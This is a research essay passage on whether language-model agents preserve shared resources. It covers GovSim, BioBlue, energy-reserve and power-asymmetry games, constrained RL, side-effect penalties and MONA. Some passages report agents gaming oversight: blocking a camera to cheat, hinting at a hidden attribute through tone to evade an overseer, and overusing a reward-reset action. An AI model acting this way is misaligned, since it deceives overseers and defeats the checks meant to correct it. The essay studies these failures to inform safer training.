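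The group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes per agent. Each agent would then get 120 tonnes over the 12-month game, compared with 20 if the group emptied the lake at once. Only extreme impatience would justify emptying it. For a sole owner with a monthly discount factor of γ, taking 50 tonnes every month is worth 50/(1 − γ), which exceeds the 100 tonnes gained by emptying the lake whenever γ is above 0.5.

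Even so, most models emptied the lake. GPT-4o did best. It kept the resource alive for the full year in 8 of 15 runs across the three versions. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main comparison never kept it alive that long, and they usually destroyed it in the first month.

Some of these collapses seem to have come less from greed than from agents misjudging how much they could safely take. Claude 3 Haiku's agents exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, yet they shared it almost equally, with an equality score of 91 out of 100. If five agents each take a fifth of the fish in a lake, they treat one another fairly but don't leave the half that needs to remain to breed. Piatti and colleagues likewise attribute most of the failures to agents being unable to work out how a catch would affect the group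 in the long term.

Overuse was also 21 per cent lower when the agents could talk, and 62 per cent of what they wrote was negotiation. In effect, the better groups agreed on their own quotas and used the published catches to check that everyone complied, much as Ostrom's villagers checked one another's cows. But they could not fine anyone. Piatti and colleagues tested a group of four GPT-4o agents by adding a newcomer after three months, with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one of the runs that survived, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others argued with it.

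A model's ability to predict what other agents would do also had a strong correlation (0.83) with how long its groups survived. This doesn't show that better predictions caused longer survival, because the larger models tended to be better at everything.

### One bad round is enough

A year in GovSim is only 12 decisions. *Theory of Scene* (2026) extended the game to 120 rounds and found a collapse caused by a mistake in a single round. In ordinary rounds, the agents took almost exactly half of the pool, which was the sustainable amount, and shared it out. In the round that caused the collapse, they divided the whole pool by the number of agents instead of dividing half of it, so nothing remained to regrow.

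Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance of making this mistake in each round. Its chance of surviving 12 rounds is 0.99¹², or 89 per cent, but its chance of surviving 120 rounds is 30 per cent. A manager who empties a lake can't correct the mistake the next day, as an accountant could. A short game may therefore make an agent look much safer than it would be over decades, even if the agent never becomes greedier.

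In the longer game, a collapse near the end could be mistaken for poor management. The number of rounds was fixed and the agents knew it, so fish left after the last round had no value to them. The best plan was to keep the fish stock full until near the end and then take everything, and the method that gives the paper its name did this. This was prudent restraint without concern for the fish, and it ended when the agents no longer needed the stock to last.

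### A single agent with no rivals

Coordination can't be the problem when only one agent uses the stock. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested one language model at a time on four simple tasks, each lasting 100 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each ran every task ten times. The work began in 2025, and the February 2026 revision still used these two small models from 2024.

In the task about a renewable resource, the agent harvests potatoes from a field that holds at most 20. If it harvests h from a stock of P, the next stock is

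(P − h + 1)^1.1, up to the limit of 20

An agent with a full field of 20 potatoes can take five at every step, because the field regrows to (20 − 5 + 1)^1.1, or about 21, which is enough to refill it. In one run GPT-4o mini let the field fill up and then repeated the harvests 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 to the end. It averaged three potatoes a step, wasting two-fifths of what it could safely have taken. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth but did not empty the field. The regrowth rule adds one potato even to an empty field, so no agent could have caused a permanent collapse in this test.

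The dramatic failures came in a different task, a test of homeostasis. The agent had to keep two quantities near a target of 100 by choosing how much to consume for each, while random changes pushed them up and down. Both models largely succeeded when there was only one quantity to manage, but with two they often did well for a while and then let one move further and further from the target.

In one of GPT-4o mini's runs, both quantities were within five of the target after seven steps. Soon afterwards the model began to overfeed the second quantity. From step 31 it raised its consumption by five almost every time it fed that quantity, going from 15 units to 325. By the end the quantity was 10,978 above its target. Near the end, the model gained about 325 points for consumption on each of these steps and lost more than 100,000 for exceeding the target by so much. It received both figures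 separately after every step.

A milder version appeared when the agent divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a balanced split, gradually shifted towards the first goal, and from step 11 gave it all ten units. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. By then, ten more units would have produced nearly seven times as much benefit if given to the second goal rather than the first.

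The runaway behaviour scored terribly, so it wasn't reward hacking. It wasn't a simple failure of understanding either, since the models did the right thing at first. One hypothesis in the paper is self-imitation, in which the model sees a long list of its own past actions and continues the pattern instead of returning to the instructions. GPT-4o mini's steps of five would fit that. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also offer other explanations, including a learned habit of treating more as better, but their experiments don't distinguish between these hypotheses. A later abstract of *BioBlue* calls it an open question why the runaway behaviour happens only when there are several objectives.

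The results suggest that a model can respect a limit for dozens of steps of a task and then start violating it. Pihlakas and colleagues add that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong.

### Four copies and one energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) again has agents compete for a resource, but they can't talk to each other. Four copies of the same model each manage an electricity user with a battery. Each user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare energy every day and needs 10 kWh every night, though it can reduce that need by up to 3 kWh. If its battery runs short, it can request the rest from a reserve that all four share. If the reserve can't supply it, the user buys expensive power from the grid.

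The prompt instructs each copy to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. It includes the information that the reserve is limited and that draining it heavily will lower its capacity for everyone, "including you", but no instruction to cooperate or to preserve the reserve. A run has 24 rounds, but the agents aren't given this number. In each round they receive the current level of the reserve and how much energy it will gain, but no history.

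The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. It regrows by the logistic rule, like the fish stocks in the earlier calculations, so it gains most when it is half full. In the harshest main setting, the growth rate is 0.611, and the first day's gain is

0.611 × 30 × (1 − 30/60) = 9.17 kWh

A user who stores all its spare energy is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so four users need 11 kWh. If they took all of it on the first night, the reserve would go from 30 to 39.17 and back down to 28.17, slightly below where it started. (In fact each battery begins with 2.5 kWh in it, so the first night's draw can be as low as 1 kWh, and the full 11 applies from the second night.)

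A shortfall of less than 2 kWh a round grows over time, because the reserve regrows more slowly once it is below half full. If the agents keep taking the full 11 kWh, the reserve drops below its most productive level in round 5 and is empty in round 14. An empty reserve doesn't regrow, so from then on each user has to switch off or buy 2.75 kWh every night. To prevent this, each user would have needed to switch off about half a kilowatt-hour a night from early on.

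Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured depletion with a reserve gap. This is how far below its most productive level the reserve ended each round, as a fraction of that level, averaged over the 24 rounds. A gap of 0 means that the reserve never ended a round below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean that it ended every round empty. The researchers varied the speed of regrowth, kept the users' needs the same, and ran each model ten times in each setting.

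| Model | Need is 80% of peak regrowth | Need equals peak regrowth | Need is 110% | Need is 120% | Need is 120%, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when regrowth could cover what they needed, so the prompt alone doesn't cause depletion. When holding back required a sacrifice, all three ran the reserve down. When need was 120 per cent of peak regrowth, the reserve was effectively empty at the end of at least one night in 29 of the 30 runs at low reasoning effort. The depletion harmed the agents themselves, since more than 93 per cent of the energy they had to buy from the grid was bought in the second half of the game.

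Grok's agents seem to have saved almost nothing. Under the study's rules, including the wear on the reserve, agents that always take their full 11 kWh would produce a gap of 0.582 and empty the reserve in round 14. Grok's average gap was 0.576, and its reserve was effectively empty after an average of 14.3 rounds.

More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, although its reserve still dropped below the most productive level at some point. The changes for GPT and Grok were small enough to be chance. Longer reasoning can therefore lead to restraint, but not reliably. The GPT and Gemini models are small, cheap versions, as "mini" and "lite" in their names indicate, but Grok did worst.

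### What selfish players would have done

Selfishness could explain this, since each agent had to look after its own supply. To check, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely selfish players would do under the same rules. Each hypothetical player tries to get the best service for itself, given what the others do, by choosing how much of its spare energy to share, how much demand to switch off and how much to request. It weights service in later rounds by a discount factor γ.

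The depletion was avoidable even with selfish players. At γ = 0.95, they keep the reserve at or above its most productive level in all four main settings. They do this without an agreement or any concern for one another, because each gains enough from a healthy reserve to make a small sacrifice worthwhile, even though the others benefit too.

Less patient players do run the reserve down. Players give service 14 rounds away a weight of 0.49 at γ = 0.95 but only 0.23 at γ = 0.90. When need is 120 per cent of peak regrowth, the players' gap is 0.582 at γ = 0.90, 0.326 at 0.92, 0.038 at 0.93 and zero by 0.94. The real models' gaps correspond to values of γ between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the models behave like impatient optimisers.

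The study states that this comparison doesn't estimate how the models themselves discount the future. No discount factor appeared in the prompt or the simulation. Agents that cover tonight's need and never consider tomorrow would also produce exactly the 0.582 gap expected of very impatient planners (γ = 0.90), so the result can't distinguish between the two.

An extra test makes impatience a less convincing explanation. The reserve regrew much faster in this test, but the users needed more, so need was again 120 per cent of peak regrowth. Even selfish players impatient enough to have γ = 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.193, while the models' gaps were 0.630, 0.630 and 0.717.

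Self-imitation, one of the explanations for the *BioBlue* results, can't be the cause here, because the agents never saw their earlier actions. They may not have understood how regrowth slows as the reserve empties, or that four users with the same needs would together take more than the reserve gains. Each may also have expected the others to take whatever it left. An experimenter could test this last explanation by having one copy of the model decide for all four users. If the reserve still ran dry, a failure to coordinate would not be the cause.

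The calculation assumes that players stick to fixed proportions for the whole game, and the search finds only an approximate solution. It also assumes that players plan for an endless future, while the real game stopped after 24 rounds. But the models started overdrawing early and didn't know when the game would end, so taking more at the last minute can't explain the result.

### When one agent has more power

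The experiments above gave every agent the same options, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) also tests groups in which one agent has an advantage. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and can each take up to $30. A "boss" has the same cap but chooses last, after seeing what the other three took. A "king" also chooses last and has no cap. In the final version, only the king knows the size of the pool, and it tells the others a figure that may be false.

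The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for six of the 11 models, as a percentage of five runs.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the pool's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

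Borah's game rewards restraint immediately, so the high scores among equals don't show that models have mastered GovSim. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, and every agent earns a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. An agent that takes $3 therefore gains one point but loses 0.75, for an immediate net gain of only 0.25. In GovSim, agents earn nothing from fish left in the lake until a later month.

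Under the same payoffs, suppose the three subjects take $10 each, leaving $90. A king who takes it all earns 30 points and ends the game, while one who takes nothing earns 22.5 points and the pool refills to $120 for the next round. Emptying the pool therefore earns the king an extra 7.5 points but forfeits all later income. A selfish king with any foresight should leave the pool alone until the last round. In the successful runs that Borah shows in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly that, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

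Power therefore let a single agent destroy the pool through lack of foresight, even though power alone gave it no good reason to do so. Across the 11 models, pools tended to run out sooner where the dominant agent took a larger share (correlation −0.86).

GPT-5 is an exception to that pattern. As boss, it took an average of 37.3 per cent of what the workers left, and the pool always lasted. As king, it took almost the same share, 37.5 per cent, but the pool never lasted beyond a few rounds. The king's share varied about ten times as much between runs, though, and the subjects may also have changed what they took. If the king's takings also varied widely from round to round, a single large one could have caused the collapse, as in *Theory of Scene*.

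This is relevant to the idea that one dominant AI could protect a resource because it has no rivals. A dominant agent can impose restraint, but the resource then depends on that agent's judgement in every round. The percentages in the table are rough because each setting had only five runs, and developers have since released much stronger models than any of the six.

### How much the instructions matter

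Small changes to a prompt can greatly alter these results. Piatti and colleagues prompted their agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, a form of moral reasoning called universalization. Groups with this prompt sustained the resource significantly better. The prompt directed the agents to a step in the reasoning but didn't penalize waste or give them a new goal, which suggests that many of the original failures came from a lack of foresight.

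Pihlakas and Kuriakose found something similar in a test where the model divided ten units between two goals. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that it was beneficial to balance the totals. This improved performance, but some runs still collapsed into pursuing a single goal. In one of them, GPT-4o mini began by giving 5 units to each goal, but by step 6 it was giving everything to the second.

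Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used only one prompt, so their results are hard to generalise from if they depend on its wording. A line about planning several rounds ahead might have saved the reserve, or might have changed nothing. The prompt also told the agents to limit both the energy they bought and the demand they switched off. The second instruction discouraged switching off demand, even though doing so early would have kept the reserve healthy and avoided larger cuts later.

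The sensitivity also matters for the argument from competence, because a capable system that restrained itself out of an understanding of its situation shouldn't need the reminder. When a sentence from the experimenter produces the restraint, the experimenter has supplied part of what, according to the argument, should come from intelligence. Stronger models might well supply it unprompted, as Gemini did to some extent when it reasoned for longer.

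### When users copy whoever earns most

AI assistants may one day share resources in groups much larger than five. For example, thousands of them might use an online service that slows down for everyone when demand is too high. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied large groups by having each model write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. The programs played the games, which prevented the models from misreading the state of the game and made large groups practical to test.

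Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies for each of three games. Willis and colleagues described each attitude with four near-synonyms, such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for selfish, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single word. The prompt set the attitude, so the study doesn't test whether models are selfish by nature.

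One of the games uses a renewable resource and lasts 20 rounds. With n players and a stock of S, a player who holds back takes S/(2n) in a round, and a player who doesn't takes S/n. If everyone holds back, half the stock remains and grows back to S. If nobody does, the stock is gone after one round, and each player ends up with a tenth of what they would have earned if everyone had held back in every round.

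The temptation to take more grows with the size of the group. Under the game's rules, a player in a group of four who always took the larger amount while the others always held back would earn about 15 per cent more over the game than if it also held back, and would cut the others' income by 42 per cent. In a group of 64, the same player would earn 97 per cent more, and each of the others would lose less than 2 per cent. Because one player does so little harm in a large group, neither that player nor the others have much reason to object until many more do the same.

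Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could switch strategies. In each generation, every user played at least four games, in groups of four or 64. Each user compared its earnings with those of another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. An earnings advantage of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the chance of copying only from 50 to about 52.5 per cent.

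In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the users as a whole did badly. This could happen even if the models understood everything correctly, because each program could be a sensible answer to the instructions its user had chosen. It is the clearest coordination failure in any of these experiments, and it resembles the spread of bacterial cheats that continued until the population died. More capable models might speed up this failure if they wrote better selfish strategies.

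One hopeful result from the resource game is that Claude's and Gemini's selfish and collective strategies differed less than in the other two games, which concern contributions to a shared fund and to preventing a disaster. One possible reason is that even a selfish player benefits if the stock survives.

Willis and colleagues note that a developer can read written strategies and reject dangerous ones before anyone uses them. Users have a weaker motive to do so, because in any group, a user whose assistant limits what it takes earns half as much in each round as a user whose assistant doesn't. Reading both strategies would only make the reason for that difference clearer to users.

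## Training methods and rules meant to produce restraint

In the fishery calculations, a very impatient owner left fish in the water only when the owner's goal also included a yearly benefit, v, for each fish left there. Ordinary training rarely adds anything similar. If restraint doesn't come by default, developers must build it into the reward, or an outside authority must limit what AI systems and their operators can use.

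### Why ordinary training gives a weak signal

The coastal aquifer turns salty after 40 years of overpumping. Suppose developers include that loss in the reward, train the system in monthly steps and use the common discount factor of 0.99. The loss is 480 steps away, so its weight is 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.008, and a loss of $1 million counts for about $8,000 when the system decides how much to pump today. The wetland dries out after only ten years, so its loss would have a weight of 0.30, but only if the reward includes the wetland.

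Ecological damage also comes from many sources. If an agent runs one of a thousand similar wells on the aquifer, its pumping causes about a thousandth of the fall in the water table. A dry winter would easily hide an effect that small.

Training an agent by comparing many attempts is difficult when a mistake can cause irreversible damage. An agent that ruins a real aquifer can't start again, as it could after a crash in a racing game. A simulator allows repeated attempts, but only if someone already knows how the damage happens and has programmed it in.

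### A budget for damage

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the system a limit as well as a reward. The developer assigns a cost to each undesirable event and sets a budget, d, for the total cost of an episode, meaning one attempt at the task. Training then tries to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the average total reward and J_C the average total cost. A common way to do this is to combine them in one score:

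J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is the penalty on each unit of cost. The training program raises λ when the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the average is under. For the aquifer, the reward could be water delivered, and the cost could be any pumping beyond what rain replaces.

The method is older than today's language models. In 2019, OpenAI researchers released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning earned high rewards on these tasks but broke the safety limits, while methods that adjusted λ enforced the limits more consistently than constrained policy optimisation (CPO).

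However, a limit on the average cost still allows some very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a system that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well below a limit of 25. If each episode were a fishery and a cost of 100 meant collapse, the system would stay within its limit while destroying one fishery in ten.

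Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on tasks in which a simulated robot has to move around hazards. The cost budget was 25, and they ran each trained system for 100 episodes. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most systems also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. On the task that all five methods attempted, only CPO kept its average cost within the budget, at 19, but it earned about a ninth of the reward of the best methods.

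Stricter training didn't help on this task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes. As the penalties rose, the robot achieved almost nothing, yet its worst episodes still exceeded five times the budget. The same kind of training worked well on two tasks where a simulated body had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest the difference depends on how often a system can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner can go a little slower and still earn most of its reward. If that explanation is right, a constraint will work for a fishery that can stay profitable with a smaller catch, but may fail where nearly every profitable plan does damage.

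Developers can also limit how much computation a language model uses. *LACONIC* (2026) trains models to keep their answers within a budget of B tokens, or word fragments. A simple penalty for an answer of length L is (L − B)/B, but this becomes negative when the answer is under budget, so the model is rewarded for shortening its answers even further. Early in training with this penalty, the answers shrank until they were useless. By the end, they had become too long, averaging 3,281 tokens, and the model solved 47.4 per cent of problems at the first attempt. With a clipped penalty, which cannot fall below zero, the model solved 48.3 per cent with an average of 2,119 tokens.

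Token counts are easy to measure, and the model reaches the limit within a single answer. Ecological limits are harder to handle this way. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) notes that most constrained methods deal with a single cost and short tasks. An aquifer manager would have to track salt, wetland and water supply over decades.

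### A penalty for closing off options

A constraint covers only the damage that the developer thought to list. Penalties for side effects are meant to cover the rest. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed the best-known version, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, even goals chosen at random. Draining a wetland would affect many goals at once, because the land could no longer be used for keeping birds, growing reeds or filtering water.

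For an action a in a situation s, the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here R is the ordinary reward and n is the number of extra goals. Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect on extra goal i if it first took the action, or did nothing, and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Suppose there is one extra goal, and draining a marsh earns a reward of 10 but cuts the attainable value of that goal from 8 to 2. With λ = 1, the action is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent drains the marsh. With λ = 2, it is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the agent does better by leaving the marsh alone.

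Turner and colleagues tested the idea in SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). Each world is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread far. An agent might earn reward for removing red cells, with no penalty for damaging fragile patterns of green cells. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing.

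In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) based the penalty on a single extra goal that a program had generated from random exploration. On four tasks, agents trained with the penalty caused about 28, 39, 63 and 75 per cent of the side effects caused by agents trained without it. They earned less reward on only one of the four. A simpler penalty, for any change from the starting state, prevented more damage on some tasks in environments that changed only when the agent acted. But in an environment that kept changing by itself, as ecosystems do, agents with this penalty usually earned no reward.

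The main difficulty is choosing λ. When Turner and colleagues set it too high, the agent stopped moving. The formula also penalises improvements as much as damage, because it ignores the direction of the change. Restoring the marsh, which would raise the value of the extra goal from 2 to 8, would incur the same penalty as draining it. A randomly chosen goal protects groundwater only if the agent's ability to achieve it depends on groundwater.

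Later work has tried to remove the guesswork from choosing λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength while the system runs and gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. A low violation rate is less reassuring when a single violation can do permanent damage, as in the 120-round version of GovSim, where one bad round left nothing to regrow.

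According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems. Some developers put a separate program between the agent and its tools to block actions that are hard to reverse. This program could stop an agent from deleting a database, but it would be less likely to stop thousands of small withdrawals from an aquifer, because no single withdrawal looks irreversible.

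### Rewards that make enough better than more

Another approach is to change the shape of the reward. Suppose an AI divides ten units of work between cutting timber and catching fish, and each unit of work yields one unit of timber (x) or fish (y). With a linear reward of 3x + 2y, the AI should only cut timber, because a unit of timber is always worth more than a unit of fish. A concave reward, such as 3√x + 2√y, gives less for each extra unit of the same good, so the AI does best by producing both.

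| Timber | Fish | Linear reward | Concave reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 27 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 11.2 |

The concave reward produces balance but not restraint. With 100 units of work, the AI would take about 69 units of timber and 31 of fish, because more of either still raises its reward. Balance could even lead to overfishing. If the fish regrow by only two units a year, the AI with the concave reward takes three, while the AI with the linear reward takes no fish but fells the forest.

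A homeostatic reward has a point at which the AI should stop. If the reward is −(x − 4)² − (y − 4)², the best plan is to take four units of each and leave the rest of its capacity unused, whether the AI can do ten units of work or 100. Somebody still has to choose the target, and a target of four units of fish would be too high for this stock.

In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) proposed test worlds based on these ideas. In one, food grows back more slowly when little is left and never returns once it is gone. In another, the agent must keep both food and drink within a healthy range while it collects gold and silver, and plenty of food doesn't make up for thirst. Pihlakas argues that penalties should grow steeply as the agent moves further outside a safe range, so that no amount of gold can outweigh them. But a well-shaped score doesn't ensure good behaviour, as *BioBlue*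 showed when its language models fell into runaway consumption.

A reward with a maximum might at least seem safer from cheating, because there is less to gain. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent had three artificial needs, to see new views, pick things up and open doors, which grew over time. With needs h₁, h₂ and h₃, the agent's total discomfort was

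D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

At each step the agent earned a reward equal to the reduction in D. Every need started at 0.5, so D started at 0.75, and the agent could earn at most 0.75 from its needs in one episode. It earned a separate reward for reaching the goal.

Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset the needs to zero. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without that action, but in only two with it. In all 200 room layouts Metoyer checked, some route to the goal scored higher than the most an agent could get without reaching it, so the agents didn't fail because cheating scored better. The best plan was to use the reset once or twice and then finish the task, but the training method didn't find it, and the agents went on acting almost at random.

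A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored learning of the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01, the agents learned it in only three of 20 runs. The rooms are tiny and the reset was deliberately easy to reach, but the same problem could affect a water manager rewarded for keeping a gauge near its target. If the manager could adjust the gauge, it might never learn to manage the water.

### An allocator that kept a shared pool alive

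The clearest success in training for sustainability comes from an AI that managed how much people took from a shared pool. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, had groups of four people play an online game with a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, an allocator divided units from the pool among the players. The players kept some as income and returned the rest, which grew by 40 per cent when it went back into the pool. The pool didn't shrink if the players returned at least 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent, of what they received. If the pool reached zero, it never recovered.

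Simple allocation rules did badly. When everyone got an equal share, each player could keep everything and rely on the others to refill the pool, and only 5 per cent of games reached the 40th round with all four players still taking part. Sharing in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round discouraged this, but a player who returned nothing in one round got nothing afterwards and so could never rejoin. Under that rule 60 per cent of the pools lasted, but none of them still had all four players.

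Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people who had played several hundred earlier games. They used these simulated players to train an allocator by reinforcement learning, with the players' total income over the whole game as its reward. When 40 new groups of real people played with this allocator, they earned about 150 per cent more than groups under the proportional rule, and shared the income more equally. The pool lasted in 65 per cent of games, and all four players were still playing in more than half of those games.

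When the pool was full, the allocator gave generously and in similar amounts to everyone. When the pool was low, it gave more to the players who returned more. If a player returned nothing, it typically cut that player off for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. This resembles the small first fines in Ostrom's villages, which also punished people without driving them out.

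Koster and colleagues condensed this behaviour into a rule that they could explain to players. If the pool holds R units, player i receives

wR/4 + (1 − w)R × (player i's share of last round's returns), where w = (R/200)²²

The first part is an equal share, and the second rewards players for returning more. Because the exponent is so large, the shares are nearly equal only when the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the previous round would receive 50 units from a full pool, about 15 from a pool of 190, and almost nothing from a pool of 150. Groups earned about as much under this rule as under the original allocator. They later earned somewhat more under a retrained allocator, but it shared the income less equally, and players preferred the simple rule.

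This experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find a good way to sustain a shared resource when the designers provide a suitable goal and plenty of practice. Simulated pools could collapse many times during training before the allocator managed a real one. The allocator also controlled everything that left the pool, whereas a fishing fleet can often take more than its quota. Its reward depended only on people's income, so it received no credit for whatever was left in the pool at the end.

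### The tension over short horizons

The allocator learned to protect the pool because its reward covered the whole game. Some safety researchers want to train advanced AI over shorter horizons, because an agent that plans over many steps has more opportunities to cheat.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. MONA trains each action only on

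r_now + r_approval

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Future rewards don't count, as if the discount factor γ were zero. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only by taking steps that the overseer considers sensible.

In one of their tests of MONA, an agent had to push a single box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole. Blocking the camera earned no immediate reward, so a MONA agent had no reason to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from a version with neural networks, in which ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases and MONA in none. The MONA agent did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the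 time.

The lake in GovSim shows the problem with setting γ to zero. A sole owner with γ above 0.5 would take 50 of the 100 tonnes each month and let the rest regrow. With γ at zero, only the current month's catch counts, so the agent empties the lake for a reward of 100 instead of taking half for a reward of 50. To prevent this, the overseer has to add more than 50 in approval for leaving half the fish.

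MONA therefore relies on the overseer rather than the agent for foresight, and the fish are safe only if the overseer wants to protect them. An overseer with the priorities of the minister who set Canada's cod quota in 1989 would approve far too large a catch, and the agent would learn to take it.

The overseer also has to base approval on a prediction, without waiting to see whether the stock recovers. Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval on a language model that summarised loan applications. The model was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, which would have helped to predict the right decision. When approval depended on how the decision turned out, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. An overseer can study past collapses elsewhere to make its predictions, but an agent trained with approval based on those predictions won't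 learn from its own harvests about a collapse point that the overseer failed to foresee.

When Heath replaced the human overseer with a trained model, the agent in the best run never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath had trained these agents very briefly, which probably explains much of the failure.

A moderately long horizon might be a compromise. In the camera test, Farquhar and colleagues found horizons long enough for good performance but too short for cheating, even when the overseer's judgement was quite inaccurate. That range is harder to identify for an aquifer, because the harm takes decades and a scheme to deceive the overseer might take a week. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, partly because it can prevent an agent from finding good strategies that people don't understand.

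### Caps and taxes

Developers may choose not to use any of these methods. Turner and colleagues warn that if a side-effect penalty lowers performance, competition may tempt developers to cut corners. A government can instead restrict resource use directly, whatever the AI's goals are.

O'Neill and colleagues favour two such policies. A resource cap sets a maximum for energy or materials, for instance by limiting the electricity data centres use or the computation available to AI. A Pigouvian tax charges users for the environmental damage they cause, so they stop when the harm to others exceeds their own benefit.

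A tax and a cap have different effects when technology improves. Suppose farms pump q million cubic metres a year from the aquifer, the last cubic metre is worth 17 − q cents to them, and pumping it costs 2 cents. They pump until 17 − q = 2, which gives the 15 million in the earlier example. Either a tax of 5 cents per cubic metre or a cap of 10 million would reduce pumping to the amount that rain replaces. If an AI then finds more profitable crops and raises the value of the last cubic metre to 22 − q cents, pumping goes back up to 15 million under the same tax, whereas it stays at 10 million under the cap. The government would have to double the tax to 10 cents to get the same result. This is the main reason O'Neill and colleagues give for caps, since they expect AI to make many resource-hungry activities cheaper or more profitable.

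*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compared rules for language-model agents that request shares of a common resource. GPT-4.1 Mini agents told to promote total welfare had an average efficiency of 0.83 with no limit, 0.90 with a visible cap, 0.96 with a hidden cap, and 0.97 with a price that reflected congestion. All three rules greatly reduced exaggerated requests, but the visible cap also gave some agents a number to aim for. Of 256 requests from agents with lower needs, 16 were for exactly the cap when it was visible, compared with two when it was hidden. The study tested one small model in a simple game, but it suggests that the way an authority announces a limit can affect how much agents request.

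### The case for changing the economy, and the objections

O'Neill and colleagues want these policies to be part of a larger change. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which rejects rising national income as the main goal of rich countries. They argue that AI trained in an economy devoted to endless growth will pursue growth as well. They propose satisficing instead, which means reaching an adequate level of several things at once without pushing any to an extreme. Their guide is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring shows what people need, its outer ring shows the planetary boundaries, and an economy should stay between the two.

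This goal is attractive because it includes limits from the start, as a homeostatic reward does, but it also has the weaknesses of such a reward. An AI that had to keep dozens of social and environmental indicators within range might find it easier to change the indicators than the conditions they measure. Indicators for fresh water or land use could also stay within range while a particular wetland disappeared.

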